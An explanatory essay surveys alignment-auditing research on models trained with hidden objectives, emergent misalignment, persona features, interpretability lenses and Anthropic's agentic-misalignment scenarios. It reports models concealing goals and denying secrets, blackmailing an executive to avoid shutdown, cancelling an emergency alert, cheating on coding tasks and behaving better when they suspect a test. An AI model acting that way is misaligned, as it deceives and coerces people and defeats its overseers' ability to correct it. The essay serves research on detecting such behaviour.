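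In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to secretly cater to the biases of reward models, the networks that score replies during post-training in place of human raters. They trained it to believe that reward models have a fixed set of biases, such as a preference for replies that recommend bottled water or for recipes that contain chocolate. They also trained it to conceal its objective. When someone asked for a banana bread recipe, the model tended to add chocolate, though there was no reason for it in the request.

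Teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. The experiment compared black-box access, which lets auditors send prompts and read the replies, with white-box access, which also lets them examine the network. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Bricken and colleagues later had AI agents attempt the same task. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), they report that the keys to success were interpretability tools, which look for meaning in a network's internal states, and a search through the training data.

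Searching the training data can help only if the data contain traces of the objective. So this objective did appear in text, but in training data that the developer keeps, which someone reading an agent's files would never see.

Researchers who deliberately give a model a hidden goal show that such goals are possible, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

### Fifty-six models with secrets

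Sheshadri and colleagues used the same idea to compare auditing tools. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 behaviours. One version subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treated everyone else normally. Some models learned their behaviour from sample conversations, and others from 40,000 documents about invented tests in which PRISM-4 had shown that behaviour. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They used two methods for this, which gave them 56 models across the 14 behaviours and two ways of teaching them.

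The system prompt identified each model as PRISM-4 but didn't describe how PRISM-4 behaved. An auditing agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the model and then made ten guesses about its secret. A run succeeded if at least one guess was right.

| What the auditing agent could use besides ordinary conversation | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5 |
| A helper model that writes openings of plain text for the target to continue | 58.0 |
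| A helper model that gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2 |
| A helper model that writes the first words of the target's replies | 51.6 |
| Altering the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3 |

Results differed greatly between models, which the averages do not show. The hardest models had learned from conversations, and later training had explicitly penalised them for confessing. On these models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and tools that looked inside the network made the agent slightly worse on average.

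Finding evidence was also easier than interpreting it. One PRISM-4 model became much peppier as a conversation went on. Summaries of test conversations described this directly, but the auditing agent mistook it for flattery and missed the behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that brief, targeted training may leave clearer traces than the long training in which a goal could arise by accident. Auditing may therefore succeed less often in real cases than they report, although a more capable auditor than Haiku might do better.

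These models fit the idea of a character with an unstated motive. The prompt gives the character's name, PRISM-4, but reveals nothing about Russia. The character's traits come from the weights.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) studied secret knowledge rather than secret goals. They trained one model to give hints about a word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. The word appeared in neither the prompt nor the training conversations, so searching the text for it would have found nothing. The model had to infer the word from 300 conversations full of hints. Another model learned to answer as though the user were a woman while denying that it knew the user's gender.

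Two of the best ways to extract these secrets were to begin the model's reply with words like "My secret is:" and to have it write the user's next message. The second method is based on a guess that training ties secrecy to the assistant character, so the model may be less secretive when it writes as someone else. Its success supports that guess, but a change of character can't be the whole explanation, because the first method also works and leaves the model speaking as the assistant.

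### Bad code and bank robberies

Defenders of the persona selection model cite a finding by Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. GPT-4o then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in unrelated conversations. The researchers had not tried to train this disposition, which they called emergent misalignment.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the time on a wider set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented nearly identical code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The effect therefore apparently depended on what the coding answers implied about the intentions of whoever wrote them.

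Other narrow training has produced higher rates of misaligned answers. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised the rate from zero to 40.7 per cent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that such a model can still refuse a direct request for something harmful, so it hasn't simply lost its safeguards.

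In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated the experiment in eight other fields, including law, health and car maintenance. They found broad misalignment after training on wrong answers in every field. A model trained on bad car advice told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit money. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than cartoonishly wrong advice.

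Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for incorrect answers. A reward is a single number, which carries much less information than a full sample answer. They therefore suspect that the model already had a representation of the broader misconduct, so training didn't have to create one.

The findings in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) fit this suspicion. The misalignment was broad but uneven across questions, and a model's internal response to a question before the narrow training helped predict how badly it would answer afterwards.

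If a company fine-tuned the model behind its purchasing agent on careless financial advice, nothing in the agent's files or code would change. But Betley's training data was deliberately bad, so we can't use these rates to estimate how often a company would cause misalignment by accident. When OpenAI's researchers mixed correct and incorrect data, they saw mild misalignment once a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but with code only once three quarters of the examples were.

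### Features that resemble characters

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a model's activations into many features. Each feature is a direction in the space of possible activations, and ideally corresponds to something people can recognise. Out of 2.1 million features, the researchers picked 1,000 that had become more active after the bad training. They then tested which ones affected behaviour by adding each direction to the activations:

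*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

This is called steering. Here *h* is the activation at one layer, *v* is the feature's direction and *α* sets the strength. A positive *α* pushes the model towards the feature, and a negative one pushes it away.

The researchers named the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona". In ordinary documents, it was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil villain, and steering the badly trained models away from it suppressed their misalignment. Several other strong features involved sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice.

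The reasoning models sometimes described such a character themselves. After being rewarded for bad answers in training, some wrote that they were adopting a "bad boy" persona or mentioned "AntiGPT", a name used in attempts to get around ChatGPT's rules.

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues, also treats character traits as something researchers can monitor and control inside a model. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), by Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues at the University of Bonn, extended OpenAI's result to four open-weight models. By steering individual features, the researchers made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text that matched these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

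Nadaf tried to find the relevant directions before any bad training. He had Qwen2.5-14B read the same reply twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The reply was identical, so any difference in the activations had to come from the description of the speaker. He extracted a small set of directions from these differences. Removing them from the activations throughout the bad training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, whereas removing random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the model without the bad training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

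### A character or a fixed goal?

These results are hard to explain with a single goal acquired in training. Insecure code, bad car advice and praise for dictators serve no obvious common goal, but a malicious or reckless character might produce all three. The misconduct also took different forms. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a wish for control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Steering towards the toxic persona led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors.

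The misalignment was also easy to reverse. After 35 training steps on correct health advice, a model that had learned to write insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.5 per cent of the time. We would expect this under the persona selection model, because correct advice on any subject is evidence of a conscientious author. So emergent misalignment is best described as a change in which characters the language model tends to depict.

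Still, the label "persona" is an interpretation. Steering shows that a direction can cause the behaviour, but researchers call the direction a persona because of the documents that activate it. Nadaf describes a rival account in which training happens to strengthen directions that serve the narrow task and also affect unrelated behaviour. His evidence, all from one model, doesn't settle which account is right. Removing his directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the intervention may have blocked more than a persona. And in his fine-tuning runs, insecure code caused no more misalignment than the educational version, and possibly less, even though the contrast between them is central to the persona account.

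Another possibility is that the model becomes worse at keeping characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes testing this by doing the harmful training while also training the model to preserve the differences between its characters. If the Assistant still moved towards a harmful type, the change of character wouldn't depend on a general loss of that ability.

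Most of these experiments also score answers to isolated questions, so they don't show whether a model that recommends robbing a bank would pursue any aim through twenty steps of a task.

The result of one OpenAI experiment looks more like a goal learned from reward. A model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems scored zero for misalignment on the main test, yet it was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The toxic persona feature was also more active in it, so the two explanations may overlap. A standard behavioural test missed the change, which matters as much to an overseer as what caused it.

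### The same inbox, different models

Experimenters can also replace the model while keeping the agent's scaffold and files fixed. In the best-known scenario from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an AI assistant has access to a company's email. It discovers that the executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair, which it can then threaten to reveal.

Leading models used blackmail in 65 to 96 per cent of runs, according to VentureBeat. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes one of the researchers, who was surprised that prompts optimised for one Claude model worked unmodified on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and DeepSeek R1.

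Smaller models behaved differently in the same scenario. In *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, Ministral 8B blackmailed the executive in 18 of 100 responses, while Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B never did. Ministral noticed the opportunity in 99 of its responses. In the 81 of those without blackmail, it usually reasoned about coercion and then sent a polite professional email. Whether Ministral noticed the opportunity therefore doesn't explain why it blackmailed the executive in some responses and not in others.

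The sequel, *From 8B to Frontier*, tested 22 models from nine developers and found that the problem had become much smaller in recent OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic (2026) ran new simulations that summer on models from six developers, again looking for serious misconduct.

Critics object that the scenarios are contrived, and Anthropic partly agrees. It designed them so that the model had no ethical way to achieve its goals, and found that models preferred ethical ways when they had them. In a more extreme version, most models cancelled an emergency alert, which led to the executive's death. Anthropic called that set-up "extremely contrived", as Fortune (2025) reported. In 2025 the company knew of no such behaviour in real use. In 2026 it described one warning sign, in which an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer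 who had rejected its code, to pressure him into accepting it.

The contrived scenario may also have affected how the models behaved. The researcher quoted by thezvi reported that Claude blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of runs where it judged the situation real and in 6.5 per cent of runs where it judged the situation a test. The low rates of newer models are therefore hard to interpret, since these models may have better dispositions or may be better at recognising a famous test.

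The comparison supports a narrower conclusion about goals than the headlines suggested. A model that blackmails someone to complete its assignment may be pursuing exactly the goal in its prompt. Readers can't tell from the files how far the model will go to achieve that goal, and this varies between models. This variation is evidence against the view that swapping the model changes only the agent's skill.

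The blackmail isn't strong evidence for a stable trained goal either. Developers trained the leading models separately, yet the same prompts led all of them to blackmail. A story about a threatened AI with compromising emails might lead each model to play the same sort of character, although similar training could also have given them similar goals. Later models blackmail less often, which suggests that post-training can change whatever causes the behavior.

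### Words a model is ready to say

A model's activations can contain content that it could put into words but doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a way to read some of it, called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measured how small changes in the activations affect what the model outputs at that point and later in the text, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. This gives a matrix *J*, and the lens is

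word scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*))

Here *h* is the activation, *W* is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final activations into token scores, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that this activation generally makes the model more likely to output, even if it outputs none of them now.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail scenario. Before the model had written anything, the list included "leverage" and "scandal" as it read about the affair, and "threat", "survival" and "preservation" as it read about its shutdown.

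"Fake" and "fictional" also appeared. To test whether this suspicion affected Sonnet's behaviour, the researchers removed the directions for about thirty such words from its activations. Sonnet then called the scenario a test in its reasoning in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none of 180 before the change.

This is better evidence than a model's answer about whether it thinks a situation is real, because the researchers changed the model's suspicion and observed the effect. It also answers part of the objection about contrived scenarios, since the model's recognition that the scenario was contrived had been hiding a tendency to blackmail. But Sonnet still refused in 93 per cent of runs, often on ethical grounds. The words about survival suggest an unstated motive, though they could be specific to the threatened character in this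 story. One scenario can't show that the motive would persist in others.

Of all these cases, the lens gives the strongest evidence of a stable trained goal in the model that Marks and colleagues trained to please reward models. At the start of the model's replies, "reward" and "bias" were consistently among the top 25 words, even when the question was 17 times 23. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without that objective. But the words appeared alongside "assistant" and "chat", so the goal may belong to the model's picture of the Assistant. Gurnee and colleagues also didn't report whether removing the two words would stop the model from adding chocolate, so the words could reflect what it had learned about reward models but have little effect on its choices.

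The same doubt applies to a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues trained to cheat on coding tasks. When a user asked it for ordinary code to check credit card numbers, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" as the reply began. These words had already appeared earlier in training, after the model had read documents about cheating but before it had been rewarded for cheating. Later safety training made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved as a coding agent. This pattern looks more like a disposition tied to a kind of task than a goal the model pursues everywhere.

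Gurnee and colleagues also tested the Assistant's ordinary preferences. They asked Sonnet to choose between options such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then began its reply with the option it had not preferred. In 88 per cent of cases Sonnet went on to argue for that option, so a reader of the argument would have been wrong about its preference. Meanwhile, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, far more than in the base model or when the reply began with the option Sonnet preferred.

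When Sonnet played other characters, such as a demon or a poet, the lens often showed "fictional" and "disclaimer" at the start of its turn. Neither word ranked highly when Sonnet played the Assistant, or in the base model. Post-training therefore seems to leave some trace of the Assistant even when the prompt assigns another role. This supports the version of the trained-goal view in which a model's lasting goals are the Assistant's, and fits less well with the idea that each prompt replaces one character with another.

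The lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and the content it captures explains less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. Sonnet could still classify text and recall simple facts when the researchers suppressed that content. They warn that a misaligned behaviour might also become automatic enough to bypass the content the lens captures. A learned preference for one supplier could be that automatic. Neither the agent's files nor the lens would then show it, so an auditor would have to look for it in the agent's purchases.
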